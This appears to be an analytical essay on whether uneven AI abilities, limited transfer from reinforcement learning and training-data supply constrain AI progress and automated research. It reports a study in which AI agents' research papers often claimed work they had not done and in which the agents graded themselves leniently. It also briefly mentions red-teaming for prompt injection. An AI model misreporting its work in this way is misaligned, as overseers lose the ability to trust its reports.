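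*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several AI systems. The systems had similar strengths and weaknesses and differed mainly in their overall level. Language, social cognition and memory for facts were among the strongest abilities. The weakest included planning and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight, which infants acquire before they can hold a conversation. Because the systems share this pattern, the unevenness is unlikely to result from one company's choices. It could still come from data and methods that all the companies share, or from measuring the abilities on a human scale.

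Human performance is the right standard for questions about employment, because employers designed jobs around human abilities. The sceptics' second premise, that gains in coding and AI research do not carry over to everything else, doesn't depend on which standard we use. If a developer trains a model on mathematics and it then wins exactly as many negotiations as before, the training didn't carry over to negotiation, however well people negotiate.

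### Levels and rates of improvement

A model can be much worse at one skill than at another and still be improving at both. Sceptics often conclude from such a gap that the weaker skill isn't benefiting from progress, but a gap measured at one point in time doesn't show how fast either skill is improving.

Unevenness can delay a weaker skill without slowing its growth. Suppose that a model's time horizon is 200 minutes for software and 4 minutes for operating a computer by sight, and that both double every four months. The weaker skill's horizon must grow 50-fold to reach software's starting level, which takes log₂ 50, or about 5.64, doublings, or about 23 months. Software's horizon also grows 50-fold in that time, so the weaker skill stays 50-fold and about 23 months behind for as long as the trend lasts.

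Now suppose that the weaker skill doubles only once a year.

| | Start | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, doubling every 4 months | 200 minutes | 27 hours | 213 hours |
| Computer use, doubling every 4 months | 4 minutes | 32 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| Computer use, doubling every 12 months | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |

In the last row, the gap grows from 50-fold to 200-fold after one year and 800-fold after two. Computer use takes more than five and a half years to reach 200 minutes, and its lag behind software grows by eight months every year. But the slower skill is still growing exponentially. Evidence against exponential growth would be a skill whose doubling time keeps getting longer, or one that has stopped improving. Comparing different skills at a single point in time cannot reveal either.

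### Time horizons in different fields

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng compared rates directly. They estimated each model's horizon on each of nine existing benchmarks and made a separate estimate for Tesla's self-driving software. Where they had results for individual tasks or groups of tasks, they fitted METR's usual curve. Most benchmarks publish only an overall score, which cannot determine both the horizon and the steepness of the curve. For those, they assumed the average steepness from METR's own tasks and found the horizon that would reproduce the score. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong when a model's horizon is far from the length of the benchmark's typical task.

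They found that models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times between two and six months. For operating a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. This is nearly the first case in the worked example. Inaccurate mouse clicks were at least one cause of the lag. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined on that computer-use benchmark to such clicks.

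Tesla's software resembled the slower case, with a doubling time of about 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any field that Kwa and Cheng examined.

That is good evidence against treating a low level of ability as a sign of stagnation, but the choice of fields limits it. Researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and benchmarks that are easy to score automatically are also easy to train for. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, mostly rely on skills that none of these benchmarks cover. METR also had very little data on fields with short horizons, so it could not tell whether such fields usually catch up. Self-driving, the only series from outside the benchmarks, improved the slowest. Progress may therefore be slower outside benchmarks, but one series measured by a different method is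 weak evidence of that.

The comparison used data from the first half of 2025. METR (2026), a January note by a main author of METR's time-horizon paper, repeats the gap of 40 to 100 times and adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR still expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

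A horizon is a useful measure only where longer tasks are harder, and some fields don't fit it at all. Questions about longer videos are barely harder for models to answer, and on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

Joel Becker, a colleague of Kwa and Cheng, turned their result into a rule of thumb in *Straight lines on graphs*. He proposes that AI abilities are at very different levels but improve at roughly the same rate. He starts by assuming that even writing quality and research taste improve about as fast as other abilities, doubling every three to seven months. He says he doesn't believe this literally, and nobody has measured a horizon for research taste. The rule is a sensible default for skills that resemble the measured ones, but little more than a guess for the rest.

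### A common factor in benchmark scores

Researchers also use statistics to test whether abilities rise together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI models' benchmark scores. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If this sum accounts for nearly all the variation, a single number summarises each model's scores well.

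One number usually does summarise them well, though estimates vary:

| Study | Data | Share of variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |

In people the figure is typically 40 to 60%. The first and last rows come from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the second from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and the third from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Epoch AI found that benchmarks from different categories rank models almost as similarly as benchmarks from the same category do. The median rank correlation is 0.68 between categories and 0.79 within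 them, where 1 is perfect agreement.

This is in a sense strong evidence that abilities rise together, but it does not show that improving one ability improves another. Suppose a company's 2023, 2024 and 2025 models score 20, 50 and 80 on a law exam and 30, 60 and 90 on a chess test, because one team collected legal material and another collected chess games. The scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variation, although neither team's work helped the other. Epoch AI itself warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes correlations up.

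Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both. Epoch leans slightly towards the contingent world because of a smaller second factor in its data. Models that score high on this factor are good at operating software and carrying out multi-step tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers are all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch doesn't put much weight on this evidence, since the second factor is only borderline significant.

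Krakauer found signs that the common factor has weakened. On four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models for reasoning. We would expect this drop if developers had moved from improving everything at once to improving chosen skills. Krakauer calls the result suggestive, and it is little more than that, because the later group contains only four models. With four models and four tests, the largest factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Scores on some tests were also approaching the maximum, which leaves fewer real differences to compare.

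### What training on one task does for others

Researchers can't distinguish between Epoch's two scenarios from correlations alone, but they can do so experimentally by training a model on one kind of task and measuring how its performance on other kinds changes.

The experiments of 2025 found that reinforcement learning helps mostly with tasks close to the ones the model practised. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice on some tasks in a field improved other tasks in the same field, with gains ranging from 6.3% in arithmetic to 11.7% in algebra. Results further afield were mixed:

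- *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains passed between mathematics and code, where the patterns of reasoning are similar, but not from either to reasoning that needs a lot of factual knowledge.
- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with unseen mathematics, made almost no difference to code or science questions, and made larger models worse at a logic puzzle.
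- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics more than doubled a model's average score on puzzles, from 9 to between 21 and 24, but damaged its coding.

None of these studies found a general improvement, and they disagree about both puzzles and code. The effect of mathematics on those two skills evidently depends on details such as the starting model and the choice of tests.

These studies mostly tested models on single questions. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which act step by step and see the results. The researchers used two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and five training environments: a web shop, a search engine, a crafting game based on Minecraft, a simulated household and a grid world. They trained each model in one environment at a time and then tested it in all five.

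Learning carried over well within an environment but little between environments. When the larger model practised only on the easy shopping tasks, its success on the hard ones rose by 60 points. Across the ten combinations of model and environment, practice raised the score in the practised environment by 15 to 79 points, but changed the average score in the other four by between −3 and +7. The mean gain was about 46 points in the practised environment and 3 points in the others. Some training lowered scores in other environments. For example, the larger model's score in the web shop fell from 29 to 10 after practice in the grid world.

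This would come close to proving the second premise if developers had to train models in one environment at a time, but they train in many at once, and breadth seems to help. Xi and colleagues got a better overall balance by mixing their environments. *LatentGym* (2026) trained a model on sequences of related games to teach it to learn from earlier rounds. After training in three environments, the model scored 14% higher on average in an unseen fourth than the untrained version did. The largest gains were in Hangman and a number-guessing game. Both reward careful guessing, which may be why the skill carried over, but the gains are weak evidence that training would also carry over to nursing.

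*CrossEnv* (2026) built single tasks that span several environments. Models trained on these tasks reused earlier results more reliably and completed more of the later steps than models trained in one environment at a time. They also scored higher than the models trained in one environment at a time on all three benchmarks, but on one benchmark they only matched the original model, because earlier stages of training had lowered performance there.

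It is unclear how far such results apply to the leading models. Larger models might transfer more, and companies train them on far more environments than any of these studies used. Reed thinks companies would have shown good evidence of broad transfer by now if they had it. He notes that when Patel repeatedly pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on this point, Amodei always returned to an analogy with GPT-2, whose broad abilities came from pretraining. The lack of better evidence gives some reason to doubt broad transfer, but companies have commercial reasons to keep their best training results secret.

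### A general pace and a chosen one

The history of GPT-2 suggests that pretraining and later training may have different effects, and Becker uses this idea in a rough model of progress. In this model, pretraining improves nearly all abilities, because developers do not select the data for any particular task. Later training improves the abilities a company chooses, because training environments cost money to build and learning from them generalises imperfectly. General progress therefore has a single pace, perhaps a doubling every six months, and companies can speed up progress in a few fields. So far they have chosen software and AI research, but they could choose others later.

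At that pace, an ordinary skill would improve 16-fold in two years, while a favoured skill that doubled every four months would improve 64-fold. Abilities would become more uneven throughout, even though every skill improved exponentially.

Becker offers this split only for the sake of argument. He doubts that reinforcement learning caused the faster progress that METR has measured since 2024, and suspects that the measurements have drifted instead. Good test tasks and good training environments both need cheap automatic scoring, so the tasks on which METR measures models have come to resemble the tasks on which companies train them. The improvement is real, but it covers an increasingly narrow part of all possible work, and a more representative set of tasks would show slower progress. METR acknowledges that anything a computer can grade can become a training environment, so a test that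 doesn't overstate the models' abilities has to be more realistic than the companies' own environments, which is hard.

This warning weakens the best evidence for equal slopes, including Becker's own rule of thumb. Kwa and Cheng found similar doubling times across fields, but nearly all of those fields were easy to score, so their benchmarks are poorly suited to showing whether favoured and neglected skills improve at different rates.

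Reed goes further than Becker and thinks that models improve only at what they practise. But he also quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who observed that "bundles of capabilities" used to arrive with each increase in scale, whereas "now we put in the work to unlock each one". This shift nearly matches Becker's split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The experiments on transfer fit that split too, since they tested reinforcement learning and are not evidence against broad gains from pretraining. The second premise is therefore largely right about reinforcement learning and probably wrong about pretraining. How much the narrow gains from reinforcement learning slow AI overall depends on how much more pretraining can improve models.

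The two views differ on skills that no company trains for. If Becker is right, these skills should keep improving with each new pretrained model, whereas if Reed is right, they should barely improve. Tracking performance on unusual tasks across several generations of models would test this, but Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

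## Whether the weakest skills hold back automated research

AI research may still suffer from the problem of neglected skills, even though AI companies train their models for it, because it requires many different skills. Someone has to choose a question, design an experiment that could answer it, write the code, keep the hardware running, notice when a result is wrong and decide what to try next. Models are excellent at some of these tasks and poor at the rest. Sceptics infer that a model could become superhuman at coding and still speed up research only modestly, because the remaining work would take as long as before.

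### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for this situation, known as Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a 100-day research project consists of 80 days of coding and running experiments and 20 days of judgement. If AI makes the coding and experiments 10 times faster, they take 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI makes them 100 times faster, the project is about 4.8 times faster. Even if they took no time, the 20 days of judgement would remain, so the project could be at most 5 times faster.

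The limit on the speedup depends only on the share of the work that AI leaves untouched, so it is tenfold if that share is 10% and a hundredfold if it is 1%. By the same arithmetic, the fivefold speedup from automated engineering in *AI 2027* would mean that engineering is four-fifths of the work, and Greenblatt's threefold estimate would mean it is two-thirds.

A fivefold speedup would still be enormous, and it would not make progress linear. If research alone drove progress and capability had been growing exponentially, capability would keep growing exponentially but double in one-fifth the time. The law rules out further acceleration only while the shares stay fixed.

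### One target or many

Lambert doubts that AI can take over a large enough share of the work. In March 2026 he wrote in Interconnects that agents do well at research with a single target, such as in autoresearch, a tool by Karpathy that lets agents experiment directly on GPUs, the chips used for training, to lower a model's error on a test. But a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and training that improves one can damage others. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stages after pretraining, is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance without such damage. He also recalls great excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, which was supposed to find better model designs automatically but never changed his job.

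The best evidence against him is an experiment from October 2026. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a small pretrained model, public training data and eight GPUs each. The agents had to produce one model that was good at six skills, with no research advice from people. After 104 hours and about $12,000, they had raised the model's average score from 15.9 to 67.3. The developer's released version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know about, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9.

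Agents can therefore balance at least six targets, which weakens Lambert's claim that balancing targets takes a very different skill. But a computer could score all six, and much of the public data came from stronger models. Matching a small model from July 2025 also achieves far less than gaining the last few per cent on a leading one.

### Many copies of one researcher

Lambert's second friction is that extra agents soon stop being useful. A data centre might run 10,000 AI researchers, but someone has to find work for them. He thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, that only some people can get more out of 30 or 40, and that few could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. If setting and checking each task takes ten minutes, a researcher can handle only 48 in an eight-hour day. Lambert illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, which assumes that the part of the work that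 isn't sped up stays the same size. His version is harsher because that part grows with every agent.

AI could set the tasks instead, but Lambert expects models to run out of ideas too, because copies of the same model tend to propose the same solutions. This happened in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where all four agents had built on the same public collection of worked reasoning within an hour and tested few alternatives afterwards. Running several copies was still useful. The agents passed ideas and partly trained models to one another within hours, and every new best score after hour 21 combined the training of several agents.

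Some of the repetition also depends on how people set up the agents. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents improved on the best published models on all 20 scientific benchmarks tested, almost entirely through engineering tricks. When the researchers added simple aids for generating ideas and managing experiments, Claude's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and the agents tried a wider range of changes that drew more on the science.

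### The work between tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that people would remain a bottleneck even if AI did every task. In September 2026 he wrote that AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, which leaves people with the "interstitial tasks" in between. One example, which he gave in an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), is working out what to do next. In terms of Amdahl's law, AI could do 100% of the tasks on a list without doing 100% of the work. As a precedent, Narayanan cites software teams, many of which now have AI write nearly all their code but ship new versions only moderately faster.

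Narayanan's argument is partly true by definition, since work stops being "in between" as soon as someone learns to specify it. The limit on the speedup depends on how much of this work remains. The limit is 5 times if 20% remains and 50 times if 2% remains, but Narayanan gives no figure. He is also partly predicting what people will choose. In the interview he said that people were unlikely to leave this work to AI because of "unknown unknowns", and he considers the human bottleneck essential for keeping control. A company that feared losing a race might choose differently. In his July 2026 conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he accepts that recursive self-improvement could bring a discontinuity that his account of AI doesn't cover.

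### Two unpublished papers

Narayanan also helped run the most direct test of whether AI can do a whole research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, rented GPUs and web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

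The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures, 9 had expected worse, predicting that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

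The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained of poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow and nearly unreadable prose. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper claiming that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the authors found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the Claude budget unspent.

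Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. An agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Only a success rate above about 78% would make two failures less than 5% likely. But these papers failed by a wide margin, which is stronger evidence than the count alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also failed in similar ways when the team gave it the second question. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

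The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and it discloses that some core members were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Perhaps most importantly, nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research resembles an original conference paper. If most of it is improving known scores, agents could speed it up greatly without the judgement they lacked in this study.

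### Later tests

Larger tests followed in the autumn with newer models, mostly in other sciences. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for 15 follow-up studies that nobody had published and for the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the checks on honesty, often because they reported work that the agent had not done. The researchers read 64 of the attempts and found that in 58 the agents had checked their own work too leniently. In 34, the agents had noticed a shortfall and carried on anyway.

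The standard was so strict that one missing file was enough to fail a paper. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that was also one of the nine contestants. When a paper needed to meet only 90% of the scientists' conditions for success, Astra succeeded on 4 of the 15 problems.

Other studies found similar weaknesses:

- In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of 168 attempts at physics research. Experts who examined the attempts mainly blamed a lack of rigour, followed by missing expert intuition, rather than gaps in knowledge or mistakes in execution.
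- In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions. Two AI reviewers rated the resulting papers high for correctness but low for novelty and generality.
- *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on searching telecom support tickets, found that agents preferred small local improvements to changes in the overall design, and that they needed human "babysitting".

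Agents do better when they receive a score as they work. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) removes the key contribution from a published computer science project and asks an agent to beat the original code. Opus 5.5 passed in 58% of its attempts. The tests have different standards, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the difference in results fits what Kirgis and colleagues found.

The weaker skills also seem to be improving. Opus 4.8, which failed both NeurIPS questions, met 60% of the individual research criteria in *Into the Unknown*. Opus 5 met 67% and Opus 5.5 met 80%. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these figures suggest that research judgement has not stalled.

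### Whether the shares are fixed

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division of work, but a company can rearrange the work so that people do less of it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain. Suppose AI can do four of five steps, a person does the middle one, and someone must check the output of each chain. This makes two chains and two checks. If the company also gives AI the middle step, only one chain and one check remain, which may be worthwhile even if AI does that step slightly worse than the person. Small improvements in AI can therefore save a lot of time at once.

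Zhou and colleagues made this kind of change when they stopped requiring approval for every experiment, because such rules held stronger agents back more than they helped. The law still applies to any given arrangement, but a company can reduce the human share by changing the arrangement. Reorganising the work removes waiting and checking but does not supply the judgement that the two rejected papers lacked.

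Great strength in one skill may also make up for weakness in another. Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of a model's. The researcher needs five experiments on average for each success, and the model needs 50. If the model's experiments cost a tenth as much, each success costs the same despite the model's much worse judgement. Better tools can make up for weakness too. The LessWrong post *the low hanging fruit of ai self improvement* suggests programs that give a clearer view of a training run, so that a model with poor research taste can still identify what to change.

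Amdahl's law rules this out, because faster coding doesn't shorten the 20 days of judgement. Economists often model partial substitution with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the speeds of the two parts, each raised to the power of its share. If coding becomes s times faster and judgement stays at its old speed, the overall speedup is 1^0.2 × s^0.8, or s^0.8.

| Speedup of the 80% | Overall, Amdahl's law | Overall, partial substitution |
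|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.3 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 40 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | Unlimited |

Which column is closer to the truth probably depends on the kind of research. The agents in *Athanor* ran 500 jobs in about four days and could tolerate many bad ideas, because each full evaluation returned a score. On the open-ended questions, Claude left most of its budget unspent, and Lee and colleagues found no sign that an agent did better on the problems where it worked longer (though these may have been the harder ones). Trial and error can replace judgement only if there is a reliable way to recognise success. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually provide one, since the AI reviewers in the agents' own review process did not recommend accepting the drafts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done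 equally well. Running many experiments also requires computing power, which is limited.

Another reply is that people's share of the work has been shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts how its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that could edit entire files. Each time the human share halves, the limit on the overall speedup doubles, from 5-fold when people do 20% of the work to 10-fold when they do 10%. If the share kept halving at regular intervals, the limit would grow exponentially.

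However, companies' figures for how much work AI does cannot be used directly as p in the formula, because p is a share of the time the work took before AI. In the 100-day project, the 20 days of judgement are 20% of the old schedule but 71% of the new 28-day one. The last part of the work may also be the hardest to automate. In his Interconnects post on The Curve, Lambert notes that to replace a researcher, AI has to outperform that researcher working with AI. He expects researchers to test ideas much faster but not to come up with them much faster.

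Davidson thinks that AI will match human researchers while its abilities are still uneven. By this, his Forethought essay means that a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. He expects greater numbers, speed and knowledge to make up for weaker generalisation. This is consistent with Amdahl's arithmetic. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, 20 of them spent on judgement. If AI finishes the coding and experiments in 8 days, it can spend 92 days on the judgement, 4.6 times as long as people do, and still match them overall. But extra time helps only if AI can do the weak part at all, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have saved either paper.

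Davidson also guesses that people and AI working together at that point might make ten times as much progress as people alone, because each would cover the other's weaknesses. If each side's share of the work were fixed, a tenfold gain would require the human share to be no more than a tenth of the original work. But the more AI relies on people for its weak skills, the less progress additional copies can add while the number of researchers stays the same.

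His forecast of continued acceleration therefore depends on companies fixing the weaknesses. He points out that they can watch their models fail at real AI research, then build demonstrations, tests and training environments for the missing skills. But he concedes that little existing data demonstrates good research taste, and that companies may have to construct data for most parts of the research process. If so, the sceptics' premise that each skill needs its own data would apply to AI research too.

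## How fast the supply of training data grows

If every kind of work needs its own data, AI can improve only as fast as companies can get that data. The sceptics' fourth premise is that companies get roughly the same amount each year. This is nearly true of text on the public internet, but companies' purchases of other kinds of data have been growing exponentially.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

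In his Forethought essay, Davidson distinguishes three ways in which data can run short, and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley:

- Quantity means more of what developers already have, such as more Wikipedia articles.
- Quality means better examples of skills that the data already teaches, such as experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems.
- Coverage means material on skills that the data doesn't contain at all, such as how to operate the machines in a factory.

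Most published figures for training data are in tokens, which measure only quantity. A developer could double a training set by adding web pages and still have no data about factory machines. A machine operator's detailed notes would fill that gap but barely change the token count. The sceptics' argument is mostly about which subjects the data covers, so token counts are only indirect evidence for or against it.

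It also matters whether a figure describes a stock or a flow. The stock is all the data that exists at some moment, and the flow is what people add each year. If the stock is 1,000 trillion tokens and people add a constant 100 trillion every year, the stock grows linearly, to 1,100 trillion, then 1,200 trillion, and its percentage growth slowly falls. If the flow doubles every year, the stock soon comes close to doubling every year too. The fourth premise therefore amounts to claiming that the flow is constant.

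A training set can grow faster than the stock of available data for a while, because a developer can use a larger share of that stock each year.

### Public text

People write a great deal online, but only slightly more each year. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They put the whole web, including private platforms, at about 3,100 trillion tokens, and the part that search engines index at about 510 trillion. They assumed that each person writes a constant amount, so the amount uploaded each year grows only as fast as the number of internet users, by 2 to 4%. At 3%, it would be only about a third larger after ten years. The assumption is crude, but the roughly constant number of tweets per user supports it.

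Training sets have grown much faster. These are some of the largest of their time in Epoch AI's records, which count older sets in words and newer ones mostly in tokens:

| Model | Released | Training set (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, estimate) | March 2023 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 |
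| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 |

Training datasets grew about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to Qwen3. Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.7-fold a year for language models in general.

Developers expanded their training sets because they were buying more computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token, and a common rule of thumb recommends 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the number of operations and D the number of tokens, this gives

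D = √(20C / 6)

The best size for a training set therefore grows with the square root of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the best size would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year (the square root of 5), which is close to the observed growth in data.

Villalobos and colleagues used these trends to predict when developers would run out of public text. They judged that only 10 to 40% of web text was good enough to train on, but that developers could get up to five times as much out of it by training on it repeatedly. That left the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so at that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The median forecast was 2028, with a range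 from 2026 to 2032.

A large error in the estimated stock of usable text would hardly change the date when developers run out. If there were twice as much text, they would run out only about ten months later, because training sets double in size about every ten months.

The forecast has changed before. According to Fortune (2024), the original 2022 version had high-quality text running out in 2026, but researchers then found ways to make better use of the text they had. The revised forecast has held up reasonably well so far. If training sets have kept growing 2.5-fold a year since Qwen3, the largest will reach 400 trillion tokens around the end of 2027. But Epoch AI's list ends in August 2025, and many leading developers don't disclose the size of their training sets. One of the last entries is 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which may be an artefact of how Epoch AI estimated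 it, since the list gives only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

Scarce text was only one reason that growth in pretraining paused for a time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to a shortage of GPUs and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. Davidson thinks the limited supply of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for it.

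For public text, the fourth premise is roughly right about the supply but wrong about what developers have used so far. Once a training set includes all the usable text, it can grow only as fast as people write more. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web grows by 0 to 10% a year. Paying people to write more would barely help. They calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

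### Expert demonstrations

Paying people makes more sense when developers need a particular skill. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes training a separate expert model for each of several fields, including mathematics and coding. Each expert first learns from high-quality examples in its field and then practises by reinforcement learning. The developers then combine the experts into one model. Coverage therefore grows field by field as someone collects the examples.

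Much of that material comes from companies such as Mercor, which hires professionals to write examples and grade models' answers for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. In February 2026, Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors, including doctors, lawyers, financiers and programmers, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which relays reporting by Business Insider. Mercor paid them up to $100 an hour, and more than $1.5 million a day in total.

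At the top rate, $1.5 million a day buys 15,000 hours of work, or about 1,900 people working full time. At a quarter of that rate, it buys the work of about 7,500 people. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of lawyers or doctors in the world, so Mercor could expand many times over in the large professions before running short of people.

Its revenue has grown extremely fast:

| Date | Mercor's annualised revenue |
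|---|---|
| March 2025 | $100 million |
| September 2025 | More than $450 million |
| Early 2026 | $1 billion |
| June 2026 | $2 billion |
| End of 2026 (company forecast) | $2.8 billion |

The 2025 figures come from SiliconANGLE (2025), and the doubling in 2026 comes from Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. The forecast comes from 茄子's (2026) Chinese summary of leaked financial documents, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*. Weinberg and Hornstein first reported on those documents in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025.

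The last row is a warning against extrapolating the others. Revenue doubled in four months in the first half of 2026, but the forecast implies that the next doubling will take about a year. In dollars, Mercor expects to add less in the second half of the year than it did in those four months. (A company raising money might also choose a forecast that it was sure to beat.)

Mercor's growth may also exaggerate the market's, because some of its new customers reportedly left its rival Scale AI after Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale. Still, contractors receive 60 to 70% of what customers pay, so much of the extra revenue has paid for expert work. The supply of expert demonstrations has probably been growing exponentially, unless hourly pay has risen nearly as fast as revenue. Nobody has published figures on how much hourly pay has risen.

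Some of the skills needed to make training data are scarce whatever the budget. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The project needs red-teamers, who are skilled at attacking systems to find their weaknesses. McIntyre told Transformer that there are only so many top red-teamers to hire, and that trying to expand too quickly produces "slop".

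Others in the industry disagree about what is scarce. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. One founder told them that the hard part is managing experts and checking their work, not finding them. A researcher worried that contractors might secretly use language models to do the job. Both accounts could be right, since accountants are far more common than top red-teamers. If so, supply can grow quickly in ordinary professions and much more slowly in fields with few experts, where each new expert takes years to train.

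### Training environments

Environments take even more work per example, because someone has to build the task and a reliable way to score it. Mechanize's *Sweatshop data is over* argues that the bottleneck to AI progress is now experts' tacit knowledge, which they have never written down, and that putting it into AI systems takes skilled engineering. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in saying this, but its account of its own work gives some idea of the labour involved.

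A Mechanize engineer spends a week on each task, mostly on the grader, the program that scores the model's attempt. A first version is rarely good enough. In one example Mechanize gives as a warning, a model was meant to submit its work to the main branch of a project. It did so in its own copy of the project and scored zero, although it had arguably followed the instructions. The engineer must also read many failed attempts to confirm that they result from a missing ability rather than a badly designed task.

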